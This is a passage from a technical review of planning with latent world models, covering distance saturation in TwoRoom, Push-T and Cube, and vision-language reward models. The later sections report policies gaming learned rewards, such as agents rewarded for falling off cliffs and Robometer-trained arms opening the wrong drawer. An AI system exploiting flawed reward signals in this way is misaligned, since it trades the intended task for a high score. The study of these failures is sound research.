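As the agent moves away from the goal, latent distance rises steeply, levels off when the agent is about 80 units away, and falls beyond about 120. The planner's success rate drops over the same range. It reached every goal less than 60 units away, 37% of those between 60 and 100, and 6% of those between 100 and 140. Of the 37 failed trials at 100 steps, 26 ended farther from the goal than they began.

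Beyond 120 units, latent distance falls by only about 4% on average, which seems too little to drive the dot away by itself, but averaging over many goals hides larger dips. *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* maps the latent distance from every position in the arena to individual goals. In one example, latent distance ranked positions accurately up to 12 pixels from the goal (rank correlation 0.91), but the correlation over the whole arena was −0.17.

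The maps show pockets of low latent distance far from the goal, such as in a corner of the starting room or beside the doorway. In three failed trials that the paper describes, the planner left the dot 83 to 109 pixels from the goal along the shortest path. Two of the stopping places were among the 5% of positions in the arena with the lowest latent distance, and the third was among the lowest 30%. All three still scored worse than the goal itself, so an agent would not have earned a reward there if the reward required a nearly exact match.

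The height of the plateau suggests one possible cause. LeWorldModel's training pushes its 192-number embeddings towards a standard bell curve. If two embeddings are drawn independently from that curve, each coordinate of their difference has variance 2, so their typical distance is

√(2 × 192) ≈ 19.6

This is close to the plateau in the table. *Beyond a single latent space* (2026) plots latent distance in TwoRoom in units of the same quantity, √(2D) for D coordinates. Once two positions are far enough apart for their embeddings to be nearly unrelated, moving them further apart may not increase the latent distance. Singh doesn't claim to know the cause, and this can't be the full explanation, because distances kept rising in two other models that Singh trained with the same regularizer.

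### Replacing only the planner's cost

The embedding still contains the position information the planner needs. Singh trained a linear probe on 350 positions, and on 150 new ones it had an R² of 0.99 and an average error of 1.7 units. Singh then froze the encoder and predictor, kept the search procedure, and replaced only the cost function.

The first replacement uses the probe to convert the predicted final embedding and the goal embedding into positions, then measures the distance between them. Success at 100 steps rose from 13 to 44 of 50 trials (26% to 88%). Using this distance requires someone to decide that position is what matters and to supply true positions for training the probe.

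The second is a learned temporal distance. Singh trained a small network to predict the number of frames between two frames from the same recording, without using position data. Using this distance, the planner still looked only 25 steps ahead but succeeded in 49 of 50 trials (98%). Even when it had only 50 steps to reach the goal, it succeeded in 92% of trials, compared with 20% for latent distance.

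### The cost of crossing the wall

The temporal cost tracks straight-line distance less closely than the decoded positions do, with a correlation of 0.82 against 0.99, but it leads to better planning. Singh attributes this to the wall, because decoded position gives a low cost to a dot just across the wall from the goal, even though the dot still has to go around through the doorway.

To check whether the temporal cost accounts for the wall, Singh matched pairs of positions by straight-line distance and compared pairs in the same room with pairs on opposite sides:

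| True distance | Predicted steps, same room | Predicted steps, across the wall | Increase in temporal cost | Change in latent cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20–40 | 23.5 | 27.2 | 16% | −13% |
| 40–60 | 35.1 | 45.2 | 29% | −5% |
| 60–80 | 45.0 | 56.4 | 25% | −1% |
| 80–100 | 54.5 | 68.9 | 26% | +2% |

The 24% increase mentioned earlier is the average over these distances. The original latent cost is 4% lower on average when the agent has to cross the wall. The cost based on decoded position is the same either way, because a wall doesn't change the straight-line distance between two points.

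This fits the order of the three success rates, but the evidence for ranking one replacement cost above the other is weak. They differ by five trials out of 50, which could be chance. Both improve on latent distance by far too much for chance to explain.

### The released weights

With LeWorldModel's own weights, the two replacements ranked in the opposite order. Decoded position raised success from 14% to 70%, while the temporal cost raised it only to 34%.

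Singh's explanation is that the temporal network learned from embeddings of real frames, while the planner gives it predicted ones. In Singh's own model, the predicted embeddings are similar to the real ones, and switching to them raised the network's average error only from 12.5 to 12.9 frames. With the released predictor, which is less accurate, the error rose from 10.4 to 18.0 frames. A linear probe's error tends to grow more gradually on unfamiliar inputs than a neural network's.

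However, the 34% comes from a second version of the network, which Singh had also trained on predicted embeddings. Its error rose only from 7.4 to 8.2 frames, so the planner did poorly even with most of the average mismatch gone. The average may not reflect the errors that matter, because Singh measured it on recorded actions, whereas the planner searches thousands of invented action sequences for the lowest cost. That search favours sequences whose cost the network underestimates. A learned cost can therefore give the planner new errors to exploit, although Singh didn't test whether this happened.

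Singh also compared four sets of weights. The two whose latent distances best matched true distances, with rank correlations of 0.87 and 0.85, reached 80% and 66% of distant goals without any change to the cost. The other two, with correlations of 0.45 and 0.42, reached 26% and 14%. Singh adds that weights with more accurate predictions reached fewer goals, but the paper's figures don't quite support this, because the released weights were worse than Singh's main model at both prediction and planning.

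The four models differed in several training settings at once, and each was trained only once, in one environment, so comparing them can't show which setting distorted the distances. Replacing the cost function while keeping the weights fixed gives better evidence that the distances caused the failures, because nothing else changed.

### Distances along the latent manifold

The manifold paper repeated the test with more training runs. According to the paper, the embeddings lie near a curved surface, or manifold, that preserves the layout of the rooms but bends back on itself. A straight line between two embeddings leaves this surface and can make distant places look close. The paper's method instead follows short links between recorded frames.

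The TwoRoom tests used only starts and goals in different rooms. With latent distance, success fell from 91% at 25 steps to 27% at 75, while with the graph it stayed at 95% or higher throughout. At 75 steps, two retrained models scored 32% and 31% with latent distance, and 96% and 86% with the graph. The released weights scored 28% with latent distance and 95% with the graph.

These tests also avoid an oddity in Singh's. TwoRoom recordings have at most 101 frames, so a goal 100 steps ahead allows only one possible start per recording, and only in recordings where the data-collecting agent ran out of time. With goals 75 steps ahead, the researchers could sample from a wider range of starts, and they found the same pattern.

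A control experiment shows that the route through the graph matters. With the same 5,000 recorded frames as reference points but straight-line distances between them, success at 75 steps was only 41%.

The graph links frames according to their latent distance, so errors in that distance can still produce false links. When the researchers halved the number of frames, one link passed through the wall and success at 75 steps fell from 96% to 73%. The weaker retrained model had two such links in one of its three graphs. With that graph, it succeeded in 16% of the trials whose shortest route used the false links and in 96% of the rest.

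Replacing the predictor with the simulator made latent distance perform slightly worse. Success fell from 92% to 84% at 25 steps and from 24% to 19% at 75, while the graph cost reached 100% at both. In many of the failures, the dot stopped beside the doorway, where any move towards the goal first raised the latent distance, so a planner with exact forecasts stays there. The researchers suggest that prediction errors sometimes make moving on look better than staying, which happens to get the dot through the doorway.

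### Other mazes and encoders

Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Planning with Latent World Models via Graph Anchors*, found that latent distance was also reliable only near the goal in other mazes. They took pairs of neighbouring positions and checked how often the one closer to the goal also had the smaller latent distance to it. Right beside the goal, this was nearly always the case. Six links away in their graph, where each link is about five steps of movement, it was the case 50% to 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

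In one of the mazes, distances between raw pixels stopped indicating the direction of the goal as quickly as distances between V-JEPA 2 embeddings did. Pixel differences had the same weakness in the earlier example of a block on a table. Sakib and colleagues conclude that these distances work only at short range because they compare whole images across walls and corridors, and that better-trained encoders wouldn't fix this.

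Results from *LiND-JEPA* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) suggest that this claim is too strong. Their model splits the embedding into two parts and requires one of them to change linearly at each step, under a rule set by the action. With ordinary squared latent distance as the cost, it reached 94% of TwoRoom goals 100 steps away, compared with 22% for LeWorldModel and 65% for DINO-WM. Its latent distances also kept rising over a wider range. *Predictive but Not Plannable* (2026) instead trains latent distance to reflect what the agent can reach in a limited number of steps. This improved on LeWorldModel in four of five comparisons, most clearly on a navigation task called Wall.

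### Is the planner looking far enough ahead?

The planner may fail simply because the goal is beyond the 25 steps it simulates. Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026), in *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, tested a similar idea on 16 robot-arm tasks. They gave the planner perfect forecasts from a simulator and a cost based on the true positions of the hand and objects, so neither the predictor nor the encoder could cause failures. Success still fell from 92% to 41% when a planner with a five-step horizon was given targets twenty steps away instead of five.

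Their explanation is that even a true distance can be a poor measure of progress, because a short forecast can include a detour, such as fetching an object, but end before the detour helps. In TwoRoom, reducing the straight-line distance to the goal is usually progress, which may be why decoded position did so well there.

On the arm tasks, with a learned world model and a final goal image, a 30-step forecast raised success from 30% to 47% for the same amount of computation. Targets taken from an expert's run, each five steps ahead, raised it to 76%. But in TwoRoom, Singh's planner reached 98% without a longer forecast, which shows that a short one can be enough if the planner's objective measures the remaining steps well.

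Sakib and colleagues got a similar result in a maze with goals 200 steps away. Doubling the planner's horizon left success at 12%, while aiming at a nearby point on a route through the recorded frames raised it to 85%.

### Is the search at fault?

Yin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation*, raise a different objection, that a planner can fail because it never tries a good action sequence, even if the model and cost would have ranked that sequence first. They call a failure a search error if another planner with the same model, cost and computing budget would avoid it. By this definition, a bad cost counts as part of the model's error.

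The three models in Yin and colleagues' main comparison take actions in blocks of five. The standard planner samples the five actions independently, so they partly cancel out. If each has a standard deviation of 1, their average has a standard deviation of 1/√5 ≈ 0.45, so the planner rarely tries a sustained push in one direction. Yin and colleagues instead sampled one action per block and repeated it five times.

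Over 1,188 trials on Push-T and two navigation tasks, failures fell from 135 to 61, so at least 55% of the original failures were search errors. Allowing for chance, the researchers put the share at 38% or more with 95% confidence. On the navigation tasks alone, failures fell 74%, from 70 to 18.

This is a good reason not to attribute every failed plan to latent distance, but it doesn't explain the TwoRoom results. Yin and colleagues didn't test LeWorldModel or TwoRoom, and Singh's planner already held each action for five steps but still missed 74% of the distant goals until Singh changed the cost function. In the manifold paper, giving the planner four times as many candidate plans raised success with latent distance by at most 3.2 points on any task. A more thorough search can also lead to worse results when the lowest-cost plan within reach leads into one of the false pockets.

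### A goal missing from the training data

A better cost function may not help if the encoder has never learned to represent the goal. *Dueling World Models* (Li, Fei and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case in FourRooms, a 13-by-13 grid divided into four rooms. The recordings ended as soon as the agent reached the goal, so none of the 200,000 recorded transitions started there.

When the agent stood on the goal, a probe placed it 10.5 cells from its true position. When it stood on any other cell, the error was about 0.005 cells. The planner never succeeded, because none of its imagined plans could end at the goal's embedding. If the agent had reached the goal, its embedding would have matched exactly, but the predictor could not predict this.

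The researchers then let the data-collecting agent walk through the goal and keep going. After retraining, the planner succeeded in every trial. The usual checks had not revealed the problem because they used data that left out the same state, and prediction and position-reading scores on that data were already near perfect.

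## Push-T and Cube manipulation: whether latent distance tracks the object

In TwoRoom, only the dot's position can differ from the goal image. A manipulation task adds an object that stays still until the robot moves it, so a plan can bring the robot closer to its pose in the goal image without moving the object. Researchers often test this on two simulated tasks. In Push-T, a round pusher, called the agent, has to move a T-shaped block. In Cube, a robot arm has to carry a cube to its position in the goal image, and a trial succeeds once the cube is within 4 cm of it.

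### A successful plan with a worse score

*PhyLatent* examines a Cube episode in which LeWorldModel's planner failed, leaving the cube 10.00 cm from its target. Earlier in the search, the planner had scored another action sequence that would have brought the cube to within 1.49 cm. The researchers replayed both sequences in the simulator and encoded the real outcomes. The failure was closer to the goal in latent space, with a squared distance of 207.37 compared with 345.24 for the success.

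Even a planner with perfect forecasts would therefore have ranked the failed outcome first.

The second number is surprisingly large. If LeWorldModel's embeddings follow their intended bell curve, the squared distance between two unrelated scenes is typically about 384. An image with the cube almost exactly in place was therefore nearly as far from the goal image as an unrelated scene would be. The gripper's pose doesn't obviously explain this, because a measure of the whole physical state also favoured the successful plan, 0.473 to 2.026. The researchers say their replay locates the error in the encoded outcomes but doesn't identify its cause.

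In another failed episode, the error came from the predictor. The encoded outcomes were in the right order, with a cost of 81.32 for the successful sequence and 227.16 for the failed one. But the predictor had predicted costs of 55.00 and 2.87, respectively, so the failed sequence looked like a nearly perfect match to the planner.

### How often the order is wrong

To count errors of the first kind, the researchers took 3,000 recorded frames and ranked other frames by physical distance from each one. For each recorded frame, they drew one frame from the nearest quarter and one from the farthest, and counted an error if the far frame was at least as close in latent space as the near one. On Cube, LeWorldModel got 45.5% of these comparisons wrong, while guessing would get 50% wrong.

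This error rate is a limited guide to planning performance. On TwoRoom and on a task with a two-jointed arm, the error rates were slightly higher, about 48%, yet the planner reached 83% and 82% of goals 25 steps away. The test compares frames from across the recordings, while a planner compares outcomes it can reach from one starting point. The physical distance also combines the gripper's and cube's poses, so an error may not involve the cube.

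The PhyLatent training method adds several losses to LeWorldModel's, including one that requires a small network to recover the physical state from the embedding. On Cube, the error rate fell to 32.8% and planning success rose from 69.7% to 81.7%. The state-recovery loss alone raised success to 80.7%. Removing one of the other added losses from the full method lowered the error rate further, to 28.9%, but success also fell, to 79.3%. That drop could be chance, but the result is no evidence that fewer errors on this test mean better planning.

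### Metric leverage

In their work on representation geometry, Hu and colleagues measure the scaling problem described earlier, where an embedding contains an object's position but the position barely affects latent distance. Suppose the embedding has two coordinates:

(0.1 × object position, background)

A decoder can recover the object's position exactly by multiplying the first coordinate by 10. But a plan that leaves the object 2 units from its target adds only (0.1 × 2)² = 0.04 to the squared distance. A plan that moves the object exactly to its target but changes the background by 0.3, perhaps by casting a shadow, adds 0.3² = 0.09. The planner therefore picks the first plan.

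Hu and colleagues define the metric leverage of a direction in latent space as its average contribution to the squared distance between two random embeddings. For the main directions of variation, this is twice the variance along that direction. If position and background each have a variance of 1, the first coordinate has a variance of 0.01 and a leverage of 0.02, while the second has a leverage of 2, so position accounts for about 1% of the average squared distance. If position and background are also independent and normally distributed, the correlation between squared latent distance and squared position error is only about 0.01. The paper proves that this correlation can be arbitrarily close to zero even when a linear decoder recovers the position perfectly.

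A test on real models measured the rank correlation between latent distance and distance in the task's physical variables, using 1.12 million pairs of frames per task. On Push-T, where the variables were the agent's position and the block's position and angle, the correlation was 0.13 for LeWorldModel and 0.70 for DINO-WM. On Cube, where the variables were the gripper's pose and opening and the cube's position, it was 0.00 for LeWorldModel and 0.46 for DINO-WM.

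Linear probes recovered the positions of the block and the cube from LeWorldModel's embeddings with an R² of at least 0.96. On Cube, however, the probe failed on one of the two numbers that describe the gripper's rotation. The zero correlation may therefore be partly due to missing information about the gripper, rather than to the cube's position having little effect on latent distance.

### Training the distances

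Hu and colleagues' remedy, SCALE, adds a term to LeWorldModel's training loss:

0.1 × (1 − corr(x, y))

Each training step samples 4,096 pairs of frames. In half of the pairs, both frames come from the same short clip, and in the other half they come from different recordings. For each pair, x is the squared latent distance and y is the squared distance in the physical variables, which are first rescaled to have similar spreads. The term is smallest when x and y rise and fall together across the pairs. Training requires the true physical variables, but the planner uses only images.

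A control model used the same variables differently. It had to predict them from the embedding through a small extra network. That network can amplify a faint coordinate, so the loss makes the variables easy to decode without requiring them to affect latent distance. The table gives rank correlations and planning success, averaged over five search budgets:

| Model | Push-T correlation | Push-T success | Cube correlation | Cube success |
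|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel | 0.13 | 63.9% | 0.00 | 64.3% |
| With SCALE | 0.77 | 68.3% | 0.56 | 70.8% |
| Control | 0.18 | 69.1% | 0.03 | 68.4% |
| DINO-WM | 0.70 | 51.7% | 0.46 | 62.5% |

On Push-T, the control planned about as well as SCALE, although its correlation was hardly better than LeWorldModel's. DINO-WM had a high correlation but the lowest success, possibly because its prediction errors were much larger. On Cube, SCALE gained 6.5 points and the control gained 4.1, so aligned distances may have helped a little. The benefit was clearest in TwoRoom, where SCALE gained 10.2 points and the control gained 0.8.

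The paper also proves a limit on how much worse the planner's chosen plan can be than the best candidate. With exact predictions and a perfect correlation, the planner picks the best candidate. But with 300 candidates and a correlation of 0.9, the limit already allows the chosen plan's squared error to exceed the best plan's by about 11 standard deviations. The proof also uses a correlation computed over the outcomes of candidate plans for one goal, whereas the table's correlations are computed over frames from anywhere in the recordings.

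SCALE gives every listed variable equal weight, so redundant variables count several times. *SWIM* (Hu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) learns the weights instead, giving a variable more weight if its change over time helps a network infer which action the robot took. Planning with the learned weights worked better than planning with equal weights on five simulated manipulation tasks. But the task may not depend on a variable that reveals the robot's actions.

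### Weak influence or saturation?

Hu and colleagues take the correlation of 0.13 as a sign that the physical state has little influence on LeWorldModel's latent distance. Bhosikar, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Spoofing the Latent State*, dispute this for Push-T. They redrew 4,000 scenes with one thing changed at a time. Moving the block by one pixel moved the embedding by 0.82 on average, about three times as far as moving the agent by one pixel did (0.28).

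They also copied the block's pose from one scene into another. This change alone produced 99% of the average squared distance between the two scenes, while copying only the agent's position produced 44%. The shares add up to more than 100% because the effects overlap. Once a large change to the block has brought the distance close to its ceiling, also moving the agent adds little.

Bhosikar and colleagues attribute the low correlation to saturation, the same levelling-off that Singh found in TwoRoom. Moving the block 16 pixels produces 59% of the typical distance between unrelated scenes, and moving it 32 pixels produces 88%. Over all pairs of scenes, they got a correlation of 0.16, close to Hu and colleagues' figure. They then split the pairs by physical distance:

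| Pairs of scenes | Typical gap between blocks | Typical latent distance | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest 0.1% | 4 pixels | 8.0 | 0.57 |
| Nearest 5% | 14 pixels | 18.5 | 0.41 |
| Other 95% | 53 pixels | 19.7 | 0.11 |

The correlation rises among the nearest pairs, even though restricting data to a narrow range usually lowers a correlation. This is good evidence that latent distance saturates. Shen and colleagues found that latent distance also flattens in DINO-WM, so LeWorldModel's Gaussian regularizer can't be the only cause.

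The correlation of 0.13 supports a warning about distant goals, since latent distance barely orders scenes that are far apart. But the one-pixel tests are strong evidence that the block has a lot of influence, and the low correlation doesn't show otherwise. Metric leverage is similarly limited because it averages over all recorded scenes. In the two-coordinate example, if none of the candidate plans changes the background, the object's position alone determines their ranking, however small its coefficient.

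Bhosikar and colleagues' results suggest that latent distance tracks the object well only at short range. Even among the nearest 0.1% of pairs, the correlation is moderate. Among scenes with similar block angles, it was 0.47 up to about 16 pixels and 0.02 beyond that. Success on Push-T requires an error below about 9 pixels, so the useful range is roughly twice the tolerance.

Their detailed analysis covers only Push-T, but they also found that moving just the cube by 8 cm in Cube changed the embedding by a median squared distance of 222, more than half of the 384 expected between unrelated scenes. The cube's position therefore has a large effect on latent distance there too, despite the overall correlation of 0.00. Saturation doesn't explain the replayed Cube episode, though, because the cube in the successful outcome was only 1.49 cm from its target.

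### Ranking the plans a planner considers

A more direct test would compare the outcomes of different plans from the same starting point. *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* (2026) proposes such a measure, the rank correlation between the latent and real costs of random candidate plans.

In *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?*, Zhang and Li (2026) executed the action sequences evaluated by two similar planners, DINO-WM and JEPA-WM. Choosing sequences by latent distance worked better than choosing at random, but it often missed a successful sequence that the search had already found. In a maze task, planning succeeded in 91% of episodes, even though the best-scoring sequence at the end of a search was no more likely to succeed than a random one from the same set. A wide search and frequent replanning can make up for unreliable scoring, so a high success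 rate doesn't show that latent distance ranks plans well.

On Push-T, Sakib and colleagues found that planning succeeded in only 5% of trials when the goal was 150 steps away. Short range alone doesn't explain this failure, because latent distance still ranked local moves well at six links from the goal in their graph of recorded states, scoring 0.74 on their measure of ranking quality.

A planner that used a JEPA-WM model's latent distance as its cost function never succeeded on any of six robot-arm tasks that involve objects, such as pressing a button or opening a drawer. Prediction error can't explain the failures, because the planner used the simulator for its forecasts. A learned temporal distance also scored zero, because the arm's travel time dominated it. Success averaged 68% with a learned cost function that first measures the hand's distance to the object and then, after contact,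 the object's distance to its target.

The original latent distance did work when the goal was a demonstration frame only 20 steps ahead, with 65 of 72 episodes solved. This fits the Push-T evidence that latent distance is most useful at short range. A nearby goal also avoids the detour problem that Alrasheed and colleagues described.

### A changed goal image

Latent distance can also lead the planner to the wrong place if the goal embedding is wrong. Bhosikar and colleagues altered the goal image on Push-T by an amount too small to see, and success fell from 87% to 32% with the same model and planner. Random noise twice as large made no difference. A person checking the goal image by eye can therefore approve it even though its embedding represents a different arrangement of the block.

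### What counts as success

The usual success rates on Cube overstate how well the planner moves the cube. In Bhosikar and colleagues' tests, LeWorldModel succeeded in 70% of episodes, but the cube started within 4 cm of its target in 73% of all episodes. In the rest, the planner succeeded only 39% of the time. Similarly, in PhyLatent's tests, LeWorldModel succeeded in every trial in the quarter where the cube barely had to move, but in 27% of trials in the quarter where it had to move farthest, between 20 and 50 cm. PhyLatent's training raised that 27% to 60%.

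On Push-T, the success test combines two errors:

√(agent error² + block error²) < 20 units

The block's angle must also be within 20° of the goal. *Supervise What Decides Success* (Hara and Suzuki, 2026) found that the agent typically accounted for 86% of the squared position error at the end of LeWorldModel's trials. The block finished within 15 units and 20° of its goal in 93% of trials. The planner usually put the block in place but left the agent somewhat off, as expected if the block influences latent distance more. LEXA's cosine reward had the opposite effect, leading the policy to match the arm and neglect the objects.

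### Locating the gripper

Hara and Suzuki also studied a task in which an arm stacks one cube on another. They counted a trial as a success if the gripper finished within 2 cm of its goal position and the cubes within 4 cm of theirs. A linear probe on LeWorldModel's embeddings located the gripper with a median error of 3.2 cm. With three frozen general-purpose encoders, the error ranged from 2.1 to 4.0 cm. The same kind of probe on LeWorldModel's embeddings located the carried cube to within 1.8 cm, so the object was easier to locate than the gripper.

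The researchers' conclusion that such embeddings can't separate successful plans from failures is too strong. A linear probe has to fit the whole workspace with one formula, so it can be inaccurate even when a curved embedding distinguishes nearby positions. On the predicted final embeddings that the planner scores, the median error was 1.5 cm, which is within the tolerance, but 26% of cases exceeded the tolerance.

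Their remedy trains the model on the quantities that determine success. If p is such a quantity, z the encoder's output, and ẑ the predictor's output for the same frame, the added loss is

‖Wz − p‖² + ‖Wẑ − p‖²

The same matrix W has to recover p from both vectors, and the researchers discard it after training. Adding this loss for the agent and the block raised success on Push-T from 91.5% to 95.0%, and adding it for the cube raised success on Cube from 68.5% to 71.9%.

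The stacking results were more revealing. Hara and Suzuki separated trials in which the cubes started close enough to their goal positions, so that only the gripper had to move, from trials in which the arm also had to carry a cube. The original model succeeded in 45% of the first kind and 16% of the second. The table gives the change in percentage points:

| Quantity in the added loss | All trials | Only the gripper must move | A cube must move |
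|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper | −1.3 | +5.9 | −8.2 |
| Cubes | −0.4 | −7.9 | +6.8 |
| Both | +5.1 | +9.1 | +1.2 |

When training emphasized the gripper, the planner got better at positioning the gripper and worse at moving the cube. When both models failed a trial that required moving the cube, the new model left the gripper closer to its goal (3.2 cm instead of 5.1) and the cube farther from its goal (11.1 cm instead of 9.8). This trade-off would barely show in an overall success rate. Each row comes from one training run, and the benefit of including both quantities ranged from 1.4 to 11.4 points across five models with different seeds and loss weights.

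More accurate readout of the gripper's position doesn't explain the gains. Training the model on the cubes' positions also improved readout of the gripper's position, yet the model did worse when only the gripper had to move. A change in the relative weight of the gripper and the cubes could produce this pattern, but Hara and Suzuki didn't isolate the cause. With a frozen V-JEPA 2 encoder, training on the gripper's position cut the readout error from 1.2 to 0.6 cm, but success fell from 29.5% to 24.4%. Giving the gripper more weight in the planner's distance function didn't restore the original success rate.

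## Vision-language rewards: policies that score well on the wrong outcome

A goal photograph specifies the gripper's final pose as well as the block's, even if the designer doesn't care about the gripper. Vision-language models let the designer use a sentence as the goal instead, and a sentence such as "put the block on the mark" doesn't specify the gripper's pose.

### Scoring an image against a sentence

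CLIP, the best known of these models, has an image encoder and a text encoder that map to the same latent space. Training on captioned images pulls each image's embedding towards that of its own caption and away from those of other captions. The reward is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the current image and the instruction. *Discovering Temporal Structure* explains that the goal can also be an image embedded in the same space, which gives the cosine reward described earlier.

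An image identical to the goal photograph always gets the maximum reward of 1. If the goal is a sentence instead, there may be no image that scores 1, and the highest-scoring image may not show the finished task.

Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated humanoid on sentences such as "a humanoid robot kneeling". To reduce the influence of irrelevant features, they moved each image embedding partway toward the line through the embeddings of the task sentence and a neutral one, "a humanoid robot". One of the researchers judged 100 episodes per task. The humanoid always succeeded on five of the eight tasks, including kneeling and doing the splits, but never stood on one leg or crossed its arms. The researchers blamed known weaknesses of CLIP, such as poor spatial reasoning, and expected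 larger models to overcome most of them.

Other methods differ in when they give the reward. *RoboCLIP* (2023) embeds a video of the whole episode and gives a single reward at the end. *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* (2023) compares the instruction with a list of alternatives, much as DISCERN compares a goal with decoys, and gives a reward of 1 if the instruction's probability passes a threshold. CLIP rewards remain in use partly because they are fast. *Reward-Zero* (2026), which adds a CLIP reward to a hand-written one, takes about 5 milliseconds per frame, compared with about 2 seconds for methods that first generate a caption.

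### Behaviour that contradicts the instruction

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, tested whether the cosine similarity drops when the behaviour no longer fits the sentence. They used Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game; Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari platform game; and a Minigrid task in which the agent has to touch several objects in order. They fine-tuned CLIP on expert play paired with instructions, then altered matching pairs by reversing the recording, adding "do not" to the instruction, swapping the order of two steps, or cutting one step out. The altered pairs still scored high, even though the fine-tuning data had included similar pairs as negative examples.

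The paper describes two faults in vision-language rewards. In "state entanglement", the reward fails to distinguish different outcomes described in similar words, such as "take the red pill" and "take the blue pill". In "composition insensitivity", the agent gets credit for doing only part of the task or doing the steps in the wrong order. In Montezuma's Revenge, agents collected reward for falling off cliffs.

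Huang and colleagues then trained agents with these rewards added to the game's own. The scores below combine success rates across subtasks:

| Extra reward | Montezuma's Revenge | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Novelty of what the agent sees | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| CLIP, latest frame | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| CLIP, recent frames | 0.150 | 19.4 | 10.8 |

Agents trained with the CLIP rewards did worse than agents given no extra reward. In Crafter, the cosine similarity may not be the main cause, because the fixed instructions did not cover events such as a zombie attack.

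A cleaner test replaced CLIP with rewards computed from the agent's coordinates in Montezuma's Revenge. All the agents in this test also received a novelty reward:

| Instruction reward | Agents that reached the exit |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Exact | 100% |
| Also pays a little near each target | 73.3% |
| Pays for steps in any order | 16.7% |

In the last case, agents kept walking to the door, the final step, without first fetching the key. Huang and colleagues treat the agent with no instruction reward as one whose correct steps all go unrewarded, and conclude that false positives do more harm than missed rewards. That comparison somewhat understates the harm of missed rewards, because the novelty reward alone was enough to solve the task. But a separate experiment that either removed correct rewards or added false ones supported the same conclusion, as did Lin and colleagues' results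 with corrupted rewards in the reaching task.

Their remedy, BiMI, pays at most once per instruction:

r = max(1[score ≥ q] − f, 0)

The bracket equals 1 if the score reaches the threshold q, which is low enough for about 90% of correct pairs to pass. The penalty f is the share of steps on which the same instruction passed in the previous round of training. An instruction that passed on 30% of steps is therefore worth 0.7.

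With the latest-frame model, BiMI raised the Minigrid score from 12.4 to 37.5 and the Montezuma's Revenge score from 0.142 to 0.162. It lowered the Crafter score to 7.95, probably because the penalty discourages repeating actions, such as drinking, that are needed for survival. BiMI alone never beat the novelty reward, but the two together scored 0.267 in Montezuma, well above either one alone.

### Opening the wrong drawer

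Many newer reward models are trained to output a score instead of comparing embeddings. Robometer takes eight frames of an episode and an instruction, and outputs a probability of success. RoboReward-8B, from *RoboReward* (2026), rates an episode from 1 to 5. The errors of these models show what happens when a policy trains on a network's scores for camera images and the network gives some failed attempts too high a score. They aren't direct evidence about the geometry of a latent space, because the scores aren't latent distances.

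Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CRITICHACK*, studied this with a simulated arm that had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 mm. The upper drawer was already partly open. If the robot failed the task and pulled the upper drawer more than 20 mm further out, the researchers counted a wrong-drawer failure. They started from a policy trained on demonstrations, which succeeded in 17.2% of episodes and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. Each training run then lasted 5,040 episodes. The simulator measured the results, shown here as changes in percentage points:

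| Training reward | Success | Wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Simulator's measure of task completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |

The Robometer and completion rows are averages of five runs each, and the RoboReward-8B row is an average of three. The small rise in the last row is within the margin of error. In three more runs per reward, Robometer again increased wrong-drawer failures much more than the completion signal did.

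Someone who tracked only the success rate would have thought Robometer training was going well. A standard accuracy check would also have been reassuring. On the initial policy's episodes, a randomly chosen success scored higher than a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time. But 352 of the 424 failures were episodes in which the robot opened neither drawer far enough, and these were easy to tell from successes. Splitting the failures by type gives

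(352/424) × 0.914 + (72/424) × 0.539 ≈ 0.85

Against wrong-drawer failures alone, the figure was 0.539, barely better than chance.

To find out why, Luo and colleagues scored the same recordings with different instructions. With "pick up the cup", average scores fell below 0.02. With "open the top drawer", episodes in which the robot opened the middle drawer still scored higher than those in which it opened the top one, 0.75 to 0.60. Robometer's score therefore depends on the kind of task but hardly at all on which drawer the instruction names. This is similar to the confusion between the two pills.

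### Which failures grow

Luo and colleagues explain the result with a formula for an idealized optimizer that seeks reward but pays a penalty for moving away from the initial policy π₀. It changes the probability of each episode τ to

π(τ) ∝ π₀(τ) · exp(r(τ)/β)

where a large β keeps the policy close to where it started. In that case, an outcome becomes more common if its average reward is above the average for all episodes. It doesn't have to score higher than success.

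On the drawer task, Robometer gave successes an average score of 0.64, wrong-drawer failures 0.61 and all episodes 0.32, so the remaining failures, in which the robot achieves little, averaged about 0.18. As a rough illustration, suppose every episode gets the average score for its outcome, and β = 1. The formula then increases both successes, from 17% to 23% of episodes, and wrong-drawer failures, from 14% to 18%, while the other failures fall from 69% to 58%.

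The researchers made a more careful calculation with individual scores, setting β to match the reward gained in training. It predicted that success would rise by 9.7 points and wrong-drawer failures by 7.2 points. The measured rises over all eight Robometer runs were 10.0 and 10.2 points. The formula can only reweight behaviour that the initial policy shows, whereas training also creates new behaviour.

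Stronger optimization favours whatever scores highest. In a restricted experiment, the policy's network stayed fixed and training only chose among 24 noise sequences that determined its movements. Some wrong-drawer episodes scored higher than successes. In one run, successes fell from 12 to 4 out of 64 while wrong-drawer failures rose from 8 to 54, so the success rate would have revealed the problem.

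### Predicting the problem before training

Because the rule depends only on the initial policy's episodes, a designer can test for the problem before training. The designer runs that policy, labels each outcome, scores the episodes, and checks whether wrong-object failures score higher on average than the episodes they could replace. The test took 120 to 512 episodes in these studies.

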